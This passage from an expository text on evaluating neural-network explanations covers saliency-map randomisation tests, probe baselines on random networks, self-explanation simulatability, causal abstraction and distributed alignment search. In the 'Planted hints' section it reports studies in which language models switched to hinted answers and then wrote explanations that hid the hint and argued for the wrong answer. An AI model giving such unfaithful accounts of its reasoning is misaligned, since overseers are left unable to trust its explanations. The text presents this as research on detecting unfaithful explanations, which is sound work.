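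Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so they stay zero in the map, which shows the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned.

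Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and found that the two looked strikingly alike. To show how this can happen, they analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Pixels in a uniform area share the same pattern of active units and therefore the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the weights are random.

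A second test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, the network did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be about the relationship between images and labels, such as how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

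| Method | After randomising the weights | After randomising the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still marks most of the digit |

A person looking at the maps could easily miss these differences. An outline of the right object looks like a good explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that people tend to accept it as one.

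### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same because it was right in both cases. An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else, so a correct map of a trained network should mark the digit. A map of a random network may mark it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on, so the results for one task may not reflect the saliency method in general. They propose averaging over tasks:

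effect = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that an image like x came from task t.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. Its map for the trained network marked the espresso, while its maps for untrained networks marked both photographs.

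This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network in some cases, so the strongest reading of the 2018 result is wrong. The method is still unsafe for ordinary photographs, because its maps for trained and random networks look alike there and users can't tell whether they have a case where it depends on the network. The evidence also consists of example maps that the researchers compared by eye. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they conclude that so many methods can pass a careful version of the test that it hardly helps anyone choose between them.

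Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. In one, they put blurred patches over the regions that each map marked as most important and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but the order was reversed in the randomisation test.

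One reason for the conflict is that the randomisation test rewards noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method ignored the network and produced fresh random dots every time, the covariance would be about zero, and so would the similarity. The method would get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the network, although its maps contained no information. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

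The other reason is that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues give a formula for how often, under random weights, a group of weakly active units outweighs a positive contribution from a strongly active group. For two groups of equal size, one at least ten times as active as the other, this happens at most about 3% of the time. In some networks, connections that skip a layer carry most of the signal past it. Randomising that layer then leaves the scores for a thousand classes strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should hardly change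 either.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomisation test only to check whether an explanation responds to the network at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Some later work draws stronger conclusions from the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on image classification, treats low similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses, although random dots would also produce low similarity.

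### Training choices as interventions

Randomising a trained network's weights is an extreme change that ruins the network. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied smaller changes to settings chosen before training, such as the optimiser, the activation function and the way of drawing the initial weights. These settings affect both the network's predictions and the explanations of them. If an explanation is about the prediction, a change of setting that alters one a lot should also alter the other a lot.

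They used an existing collection of 30,000 small image classifiers, all with the same architecture of three layers and 4,970 parameters. The makers of the collection had drawn each network's settings at random, as in a medical trial that assigns treatments by lot, so differences between groups of networks reflect the effects of the settings. For a given image, the effect of changing a setting from h′ to h is the distance between the two results:

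effect = k(Y_h, Y_h) − 2k(Y_h, Y_h′) + k(Y_h′, Y_h′)

Y_h is the prediction of a network trained with setting h, and k is a function that measures similarity. Replacing the predictions with saliency maps gives the effect on the explanation. As a benchmark, Karimi and colleagues included an "explanation" that repeats the prediction. This explanation is useless to people, but the effects on it match the effects on the prediction perfectly.

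No real method came close to this benchmark. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation between the two effects was higher in more accurate networks but still moderate. To estimate how much of a setting's influence on the map passes through the prediction, the researchers shuffled the predictions, recomputed the maps and measured the correlation again. By this estimate, methods fell further short of the benchmark as networks became more accurate. For GradCAM, which passed the randomisation test, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction.

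A faithful explanation should track what a prediction depends on, though the result is worrying if the purpose of a map is to track the prediction itself. If two insurers assigned a man the same risk, one because of his fingers and the other because of his teeth, the correct explanations would differ, and the benchmark would count that difference as a fault. Accurate networks also agree on most images, so there is little variation in the predictions for the maps to track. The study therefore gives good evidence that saliency maps vary for reasons other than the prediction, but much weaker evidence that this variation is an error.

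### Comparing findings with a randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported activity related to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a large number of locations in the brain without allowing for the fact that some would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. The remedy it proposes is to run the whole analysis on randomised networks as well and report how often they do as well as the real one:

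p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of randomised networks. If the real network beats all of 100 randomised ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means that a network that has learned nothing would be unlikely to produce the finding.

The paper applies this test to probes. A probe is a simple model that learns to read a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take an accurate probe as evidence that the network has worked the property out. The experiments compared trained language models with 100 randomised versions of each:

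- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised copies, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from a small model called Pythia-160m. The model's vectors for individual words, before any further processing, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, while trained layers raised it slightly.

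Probes can succeed on a random network because the input words contain much of the answer. Random layers still give "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, and the probe can learn which one goes with bad reviews. If we only compare the probe's accuracy with guessing, we therefore credit the network with information that was already in its input.

The test measures different things depending on which parts of the network are randomised. The Pythia test kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so it measured what the trained layers add to the word vectors. Randomising the word vectors too would have measured how much the model had learned altogether. As with saliency maps, a better result on the trained network than on a randomised one rules out one way the finding could be spurious, but does not show that the explanation is correct.

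*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also sets out a general way to say what an explanation should get right. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions about a network, and it scores the explanation e by its average error:

error(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives)

D measures how far apart two answers are. Anyone using this score has to state which questions count, what forms an explanation may take and how to measure mistakes. Ordinary fidelity is the case where every question has the form "what does the model output for this input?"

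A small example in the paper shows why the choice of questions matters. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone could explain the output as coming through A alone, B alone or both, and all three explanations predict the right output for every input. Choosing the simplest explanation would not help, because it would rule out the correct one and leave a tie between the other two. Telling them apart requires intervening on the units. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the A-only explanation. Researchers can test real networks the same way by swapping internal states between inputs.

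### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

People who only have access to a language model's inputs and outputs can't set its internal units, but they can test its explanations of its own answers by asking further questions. For instance, when GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes and gave the reason that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

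The example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, who call the property they test counterfactual simulatability: whether an explanation lets people work out what the model would say in other cases. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes several related questions that the explanation may bear on.
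3. People judge what answer the explanation implies for each question. If it implies none, they set the question aside.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions.

Precision is the share of these remaining questions on which the model gives the answer that people inferred:

precision = (questions where the inferred and actual answers match) / (questions where people could infer an answer)

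If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers. "Muslims do not eat pork" covers a narrower range of questions than "humans do not eat meat", so it has lower generality even if both have the same precision.

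For yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, so about one in five inferences from them was wrong. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were not substantially better than those they wrote afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation, so training a model to produce explanations that people like may not make them more accurate.

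To check that their measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The judgements in the third step were less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between people was 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on a second task about which of two replies to an online post is better. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so it could replace them in larger tests.

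Precision can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. A person who knows that penguins can't fly might predict the model's answer about penguins without reading any explanation, but the correct prediction would still count towards the explanation's precision. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this by having people and language models predict a model's answers first without its explanations and then with them, and counting only the improvement in the explanations' favour. Conversely, a model might give the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks and then answer that pigs can't, because it wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. The explanation could be faithful, but the mistake about pigs would lower its precision.

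### Planted hints

A related test checks whether an explanation leaves out a cause. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. An explanation that cites only the facts of the question then falsely implies that the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

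Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the hints and instead gave arguments for the wrong answers.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A long written chain of reasoning can therefore omit what changed the answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

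The rate at which models mention hints depends on which switches researchers count. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions and mentions the hint on five of them, a rate of 25%. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so perhaps four of the switches would have happened without the hint. Excluding those four raises the rate to 31% if all five mentions are among the other 16. A mention is also weaker evidence than an omission, because a model can cite a hint that made no difference to its answer. Only removing the hint would reveal this.

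Planted hints work well as a test because the researcher knows exactly what changed, but they provide little evidence about the reasons a model omits when there is no hint. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the wider problem that many plausible stories can justify the same answer after the fact.

### Edited reviews and the trouble with altered inputs

Changing only one aspect of a text is harder than adding a hint. In the Casablanca example, replacing "BLT" with "pork belly" keeps the pork but removes an American sandwich. GPT-4's first answer may have depended on the sandwich, in which case its explanation was wrong. The comparison alone can't show the true reason.

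CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, relies on people to make such edits. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers rewrote the reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) without changing anything else, for example by turning a positive opinion of the service into a negative one. This produced a total of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every concept and gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

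The benchmark tests methods that claim to say how much a concept affects a predictor's output. Running the predictor f on an original review x and its edited version x̃ gives the actual effect, f(x̃) − f(x). The explanation method has to estimate that effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the average distance between the two:

error = (1/n) × Σ distance(f(x̃) − f(x), estimated effect)

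The sum runs over the n pairs of reviews. For example, a predictor might give a review 4.2 stars and the version with bad service 3.0. The actual effect is −1.2 stars, so a method that estimates −0.5 has an error of 0.7 for this pair. CEBaB makes the same kind of comparison using the predictor's probabilities for all five ratings.

The edited review must differ from the original only in the chosen concept. It doesn't have to describe a real meal, because this score is about the predictor. The ideal comparison would be the review that the same diner would have written about the same meal with worse service, but nobody can observe that. An editor who changes "the waiter was friendly" to "the waiter was so rude that we nearly left" makes the service negative, as instructed, but also makes the language much stronger. A predictor that responds to strong language would then show a larger effect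 than the change in service alone would produce.

Wu and colleagues also use a substitute for editing that takes less work. They find another real review that has the desired label for service and matches the original on the other three concepts. This provided 74,574 pairs for training, compared with 19,684 from the edits. Both reviews in each pair are natural text, but they may differ in length, style, type of restaurant and much else. An edited review keeps more of the original but may sound artificial.

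With images, unnatural inputs are a bigger problem. A classifier's response to a photograph with a grey square on it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs. Binder and colleagues therefore used patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours but removes the detail. They acknowledge that the altered images are still partly implausible and that another way of altering them would give different measurements. Searching for the nearest input that changes a decision can also produce unnatural inputs.

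A control edit can help separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of the edit itself. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a boat, and covering the boat with a grey square lowers this to 30%. If the same square over empty sky lowers it to 60%, then half of the original fall may come from the square rather than from hiding the boat.

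## Matching a causal model to a network's internal states

Researchers can intervene on a network's internal states to distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) sets out a three-stage method for this. A researcher writes a small causal model that might describe the network's computation, assigns each of the model's variables to a part of the network, and tests whether intervening on that part has the same effect as intervening on the variable. If the effects always match, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

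### Swapping part of a sum

An introductory post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible causal model adds the first two numbers and then the third:

- S ← x + y
- Output ← S + z

Another adds the last two numbers first:

- S ← y + z
- Output ← x + S

Both models give the right sum for every input, such as 9 for 1, 3, 5, so we cannot tell from the network's ordinary outputs which model describes it.

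Suppose a researcher suspects that one part of the network stores S. She runs the network on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and records that part's state. She then runs the network on a base input, 1, 3, 5, but replaces the part's state with the recorded one. This is an interchange intervention, and its result depends on what the part stores.

| What the part stores | Its value for the source | Output for the base after the swap |
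|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| y + z | 11 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| x + z | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | – | 9 |

An output of 14 is evidence that the network adds the first two numbers and stores the result in this part. But one pair of inputs is not enough, and some pairs can't show which partial sum the network stores. If the base input is 1, 2, 3, for example, all three partial sums lead to an output of 12, because each number in the source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base.

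Probes can't replace this test. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the part that stores x + y may also be correlated with z. A probe could then read z from it even if the network never uses that information. A swap changes the output only through information the network uses.

### The formal condition

Call the network N and the causal model C. The condition treats both as structural causal models. C is a causal abstraction of N if, for every intervention i under consideration:

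τ(Solve(Nᵢ)) = Solve(C_ω(i))

- i is an intervention on the network, and Nᵢ is the network with that intervention in place.
- Solve runs a model's equations and returns the values of all its variables.
- τ translates the values of the network's variables into values of the causal model's variables.
- ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the causal model, and C_ω(i) is the causal model with that intervention in place.

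On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the causal model. The condition requires both procedures to give the same result.

The alignment map determines both translations. It assigns each variable X of the causal model a group of network variables, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that converts the group's state into a value of X. The groups may not overlap, and the map ignores network variables outside them.

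In the addition example, the left side of the equation describes running the network on 1, 3, 5 with the chosen part overwritten by its state for 4, 5, 6. The network outputs 14, and π_S translates the part's state as S = 9. On the right side, applying do(S = 9) to the causal model with inputs 1, 3, 5 gives S = 9 and an output of 14, so the two sides agree.

The researcher can run the network and the causal model on the same input and take the state of the part to mean whatever value S has in the causal model, so she doesn't need to know in advance how the network encodes 9. If the part has the same state for two inputs with different values of S, its states can't be translated into values of S, and the hypothesis about that part is false.

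This theory is older than its use on neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues credit the condition to Rubenstein and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 as a test of whether two causal models consistently describe the same system. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added the requirement that the groups be separate. The 2021 paper turned the condition into an experimental method for networks, and the 2025 paper extends it to variables that a network spreads across overlapping sets of neurons.

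### Interchange intervention accuracy

Checking the condition completely is feasible only for small problems. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source for each part of the network. Real networks also rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Researchers therefore usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

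accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = C(b, s)]

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input b and a source input s. N(b, s) is the network's output for b after the swap from s, and C(b, s) is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and this formula gives ordinary fidelity. Fidelity therefore tests a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output, as Geiger and colleagues show for the local surrogates that LIME produces. A network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still score badly under swaps, because it computes the right answers differently from the causal model.

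A score means little without a baseline. For the addition network, a part with no effect on the output would score 6.7%, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum that often, and in those cases the causal model also predicts no change. When the only outputs are yes and no, such a part can easily score 50% or more.

Activation patching is a loose term for overwriting part of a network's internal state. The new value can come from another input, which makes the patch an interchange intervention, or it can be zero, an average or random noise. Without a causal model to predict the result, a patch shows that a part matters to the output but not what it represents.

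Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces a part's state with one from a random source input that has the same value of the corresponding variable in the causal model. It also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with states from unrelated inputs, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. For the base input 1, 3, 5, a suitable source is 2, 2, 7, because its first two numbers also add up to 4. The output stays at 9 if the part stores x + y, but becomes 1 + 9 = 10 if it stores y + z. Scrubbing therefore tests whether the output stays the same when the hypothesis implies it should, while most interchange interventions test whether the output changes to a particular new value. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses the causal model only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on it.

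### Distributed alignment search

The hardest step is often finding the part of the network that matches the causal model. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues searched for such parts in networks that judged how two sentences are related, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on BERT, was 88.5% accurate, and parts of it matched a causal model that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network was 46.3% accurate and showed no such structure.

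This kind of search fails if a network spreads a variable across many neurons and uses the same neurons for other variables. Suppose that the addition network stores both S = x + y and z in two neurons, according to these equations:

- Neuron 1 ← 0.6 × S − 0.8 × z
- Neuron 2 ← 0.8 × S + 0.6 × z
- Output ← −0.2 × Neuron 1 + 1.4 × Neuron 2

The network always outputs S + z, as it should. For the base 1, 3, 5, the neurons have values −1.6 and 6.2. For the source 4, 5, 6, they have values 0.6 and 10.8. Swapping in only the first neuron gives an output of 8.56, swapping in only the second gives 15.44, and swapping in both gives 15. None of these is 14, although the network does compute x + y.

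Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), deals with this by rotating the activations into new coordinates before the swap:

1. Rotate the two activation vectors. With the right rotation, the base becomes (4, 5) and the source (9, 6), so the first coordinate is S and the second is z.
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's. This gives (9, 5).
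3. Rotate back. The neurons are now at 1.4 and 10.2.
4. Run the rest of the network, which outputs 14.

In general, the chosen variable may occupy several of the new coordinates. The whole operation is then:

h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the activation vectors for the base and the source. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace holding the variable. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the two vectors that lies in this subspace, so the rest of the base activation is unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

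To find R, the researcher starts with a random rotation and trains it to minimise:

loss = Σ cross-entropy(C(b, s), N(b, s))

This penalises the network's output after the swap for departing from the causal model's. Training adjusts only the rotation, while the network's weights and the causal model stay fixed. (Researchers can also do the reverse and train a network so that it responds to swaps as a causal model does.)

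The original version of DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. Trying every number for a vector of 1,024 activations would take up to 1,024 separate runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoided this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. It begins with a soft boundary, so coordinates near the edge of the subspace come partly from the base and partly from the source. Training gradually sharpens the boundary until each coordinate comes entirely from one or the other.

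In the first experiments, distributed alignment search found perfect matches on two tasks, in which small networks judged whether objects were the same or whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Further tests showed that the part that seemed to represent entailment could be divided into smaller parts that represented the individual words. The network may therefore not have computed the relation at that point, since transferring the representations of both words also transfers any relation between them. The representation of sameness could not be divided this way, which is stronger evidence that the network had computed sameness.

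The method also requires a causal model that a computer can run, because training uses the output that each swap should produce. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the causal model's final output, so they ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. For multiple-choice questions, the variable might be the position of the correct option. If it is second in the base question and fourth in the source question, the swap should make the network choose the fourth label in the base question. The researcher doesn't have to supply correct answers, because the network's own probabilities show which position it favours.

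On a benchmark for locating variables, this approach did about as well as training against a full causal model with the same amount of data and training. It can show where a network stores the position of its answer, but not how the network found the answer.

### How Alpaca compared prices

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt gave an instruction, such as to say yes only if an item costs between $1.30 and $8.55, followed by a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

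| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Accuracy with a random rotation | Best accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | About 50% | 85% or more |
| Both boundaries | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | About 50% | 85% or more |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the two limits | About 60% | About 72% |
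| Bracket | The pair of limits | About 60% | About 72% |

Suppose the base question is whether $9 is between $2 and $7, and the source question is whether $1 is between $3 and $8. The right answer to both is no, because $9 is above its upper limit and $1 is below its lower limit. If Alpaca stores the result of each comparison separately, replacing the base's upper-limit result with the source's should change the answer to yes. If Alpaca stores the limits themselves, replacing the base's limits with the source's means comparing $9 with $3 and $8, so the answer should stay no. The midpoint model also predicts no.

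The results favour the two models based on separate comparisons. Their scores matched Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which normally limits how high the score can go. The other two models scored only about 12 percentage points above their baselines. The two favoured models are compatible with each other, because the left-boundary model leaves the upper comparison to the output step.

Each rotation had 16.8 million trainable numbers, and the researchers reported the best of three training runs. A search this flexible might find a spurious match, and comparison with random rotations is a weak check because those rotations weren't trained. Stronger evidence against a spurious match is that the two successful models scored high only in certain layers and at certain words, while the same training elsewhere produced scores close to the baseline.

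### How Llama adds months

The more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It found that the model uses ordinary addition. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model could instead have moved six steps around the circle from August to February.

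The researchers first used distributed alignment search to locate the steps of the computation. If they successfully moved the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model would answer December. Just before the main block of neurons in layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number of months worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the answer became available. Results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums were very similar, although the researchers trained a separate rotation for each task.

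This shows where Llama combines its inputs but not how, since moving around a circle and adding numbers lead to the same month. To distinguish between the two, the researchers took the internal state for "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, where it should produce February if the model uses ordinary sums. For months, such swaps produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers these questions correctly on its own. Across months, weekdays and hours, they did so at least 40% of the time.

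The opposite swap is more revealing. When the researchers moved the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. On a circle of 12 months, 9 and 21 are the same point, September, but in this experiment they produced different numbers. The model output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting an odd error in which it added 100 to the sum, such as 114 instead of 14. The swap never made the model more likely to output a month.

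These swaps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, Llama gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October (the correct answer is June). When the researchers moved states from questions it had answered wrongly into addition problems, the correct sum, such as 10 + 20 = 30 for the October question, appeared 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

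The circle of months is present where the network processes the word "August". But at the end of the question, where Llama computes the answer, a circular arrangement of the answers is reliably detectable only from about layer 22. In layer 18, the model represents the sum by its position in several cycles of different lengths, including 2, 5 and 10. These lengths suit decimal numbers rather than 12 months or seven days. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, and the model uses the same 28 for all four tasks.

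In a further experiment, altering the model's position in these cycles changed its answers, but only after the researchers amplified the signal to ten times its normal strength. They take this to suggest that the cycles alone may not fully determine what later layers do. The 40% and 60% success rates are also consistent with other mechanisms operating alongside addition.

### Finding the inputs for which a causal model holds

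An accuracy of 60% could mean that a causal model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs for which the network gives the correct answer.
2. Choose a part of the network for each variable, for example by distributed alignment search.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them, in both directions, have the results that the causal model predicts. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
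4. Train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to this group.

They tried this on a small language model they had trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. Their first, crude hypothesis, that a certain part of the network stores the final answer, had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. The largest group of linked inputs contained mainly cases where "A and B" was false. In these cases the answer equals C, which suggests that the part stores C instead of the answer.

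A calculation supports this. Suppose the part stores only C, and A, B and C are independent. If C is true in the source, the network outputs "true" after the swap, as the crude hypothesis predicts. If C is false in the source, the network outputs the base's value of "A and B", while the hypothesis predicts the source's value. These two values are each true a quarter of the time, so they agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)², or 62.5%. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the figure the researchers observed.

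They then added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable and repeated the process, which led them to another part of the network, where A is stored. The resulting causal model first computes "A and B", then uses the result to compute "(A and B) or C". The intermediate step distinguishes this model from one that computes "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input.

In another test, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. In the causal model, Gemma finds the statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs had a link. The causal model worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. A classifier based only on position selected a group of new inputs in which interchange intervention accuracy was 90%. Accuracy was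 98% in the group selected by a classifier based on features of the network's activations, so position does not fully explain where the causal model holds.

High accuracy within a group can still be misleading. In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within groups of cities that share a language, such as English or Spanish. When both cities are English-speaking, the causal model predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged, so even a part with no effect on the output would pass. Li and colleagues therefore treat this result as a failure to isolate language. Users of their method can catch this problem by checking how often the causal model predicts a change within each group.

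Restricting a causal model to some inputs makes it more accurate but less general. The method works only if the researcher already has a task and a candidate causal model. Most hypotheses Li and colleagues tested had a single intermediate variable. They expect large groups to be harder to find when a causal model has several interacting variables, because small errors in matching each one can accumulate.

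## Training a copy to behave like the original under interventions

Instead of searching a finished network for causal structure, researchers can train a network until it responds to swaps as another model does. Combined with distillation, this produces a student that must match its teacher both on ordinary inputs and after interventions:

loss = Σ D(T(x), S(x)) + λ × Σ D(Tᵢ(x), Sⱼ(x))

T is the teacher, S is the student, and D measures how far apart two outputs are, usually by cross-entropy with soft targets. The first sum is ordinary distillation. In the second sum, i is an intervention on the teacher, such as an edit to its input or a swap of its internal states, and j is the corresponding intervention on the student. λ sets the weight of the counterfactual matching.

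The second term penalizes the insurer's student that relied on stained teeth. The first term is zero for that student because it matches its teacher on every file. But the two disagree about a man who has scrubbed only his fingers, so including him in the training forces the student to change.

*Learning to Focus* (2025) weights the two terms by λ and 1 − λ, and makes its counterfactual inputs by deleting words that seem to distract the student. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) uses ordinary task training as the first term and matching under swaps as the second.

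### When the teacher is a causal model

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training. The teacher is a small, hand-written causal model, and the student is a neural network. For each pair of inputs, the researchers run both models on one input, but set a variable in the causal model and the matching part of the network to the values they take on the other input. They then train the network to give the causal model's output.

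Their smallest example is a network that computes "A and B", where true counts as 1 and false as 0:

- Unit 1 ← 0.45 × A + 0.05 × B
- Unit 2 ← 0.05 × A + 0.5 × B
- Output ← true if Unit 1 + Unit 2 is greater than 1

The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. Suppose that, according to the causal model, Unit 1 stores A and Unit 2 stores B. If only B is true in the base input and only A is true in the source input, replacing Unit 1's value with its value from the source input should make the output true, because A and B are now both true. But the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the output is false. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 give the result the causal model predicts, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

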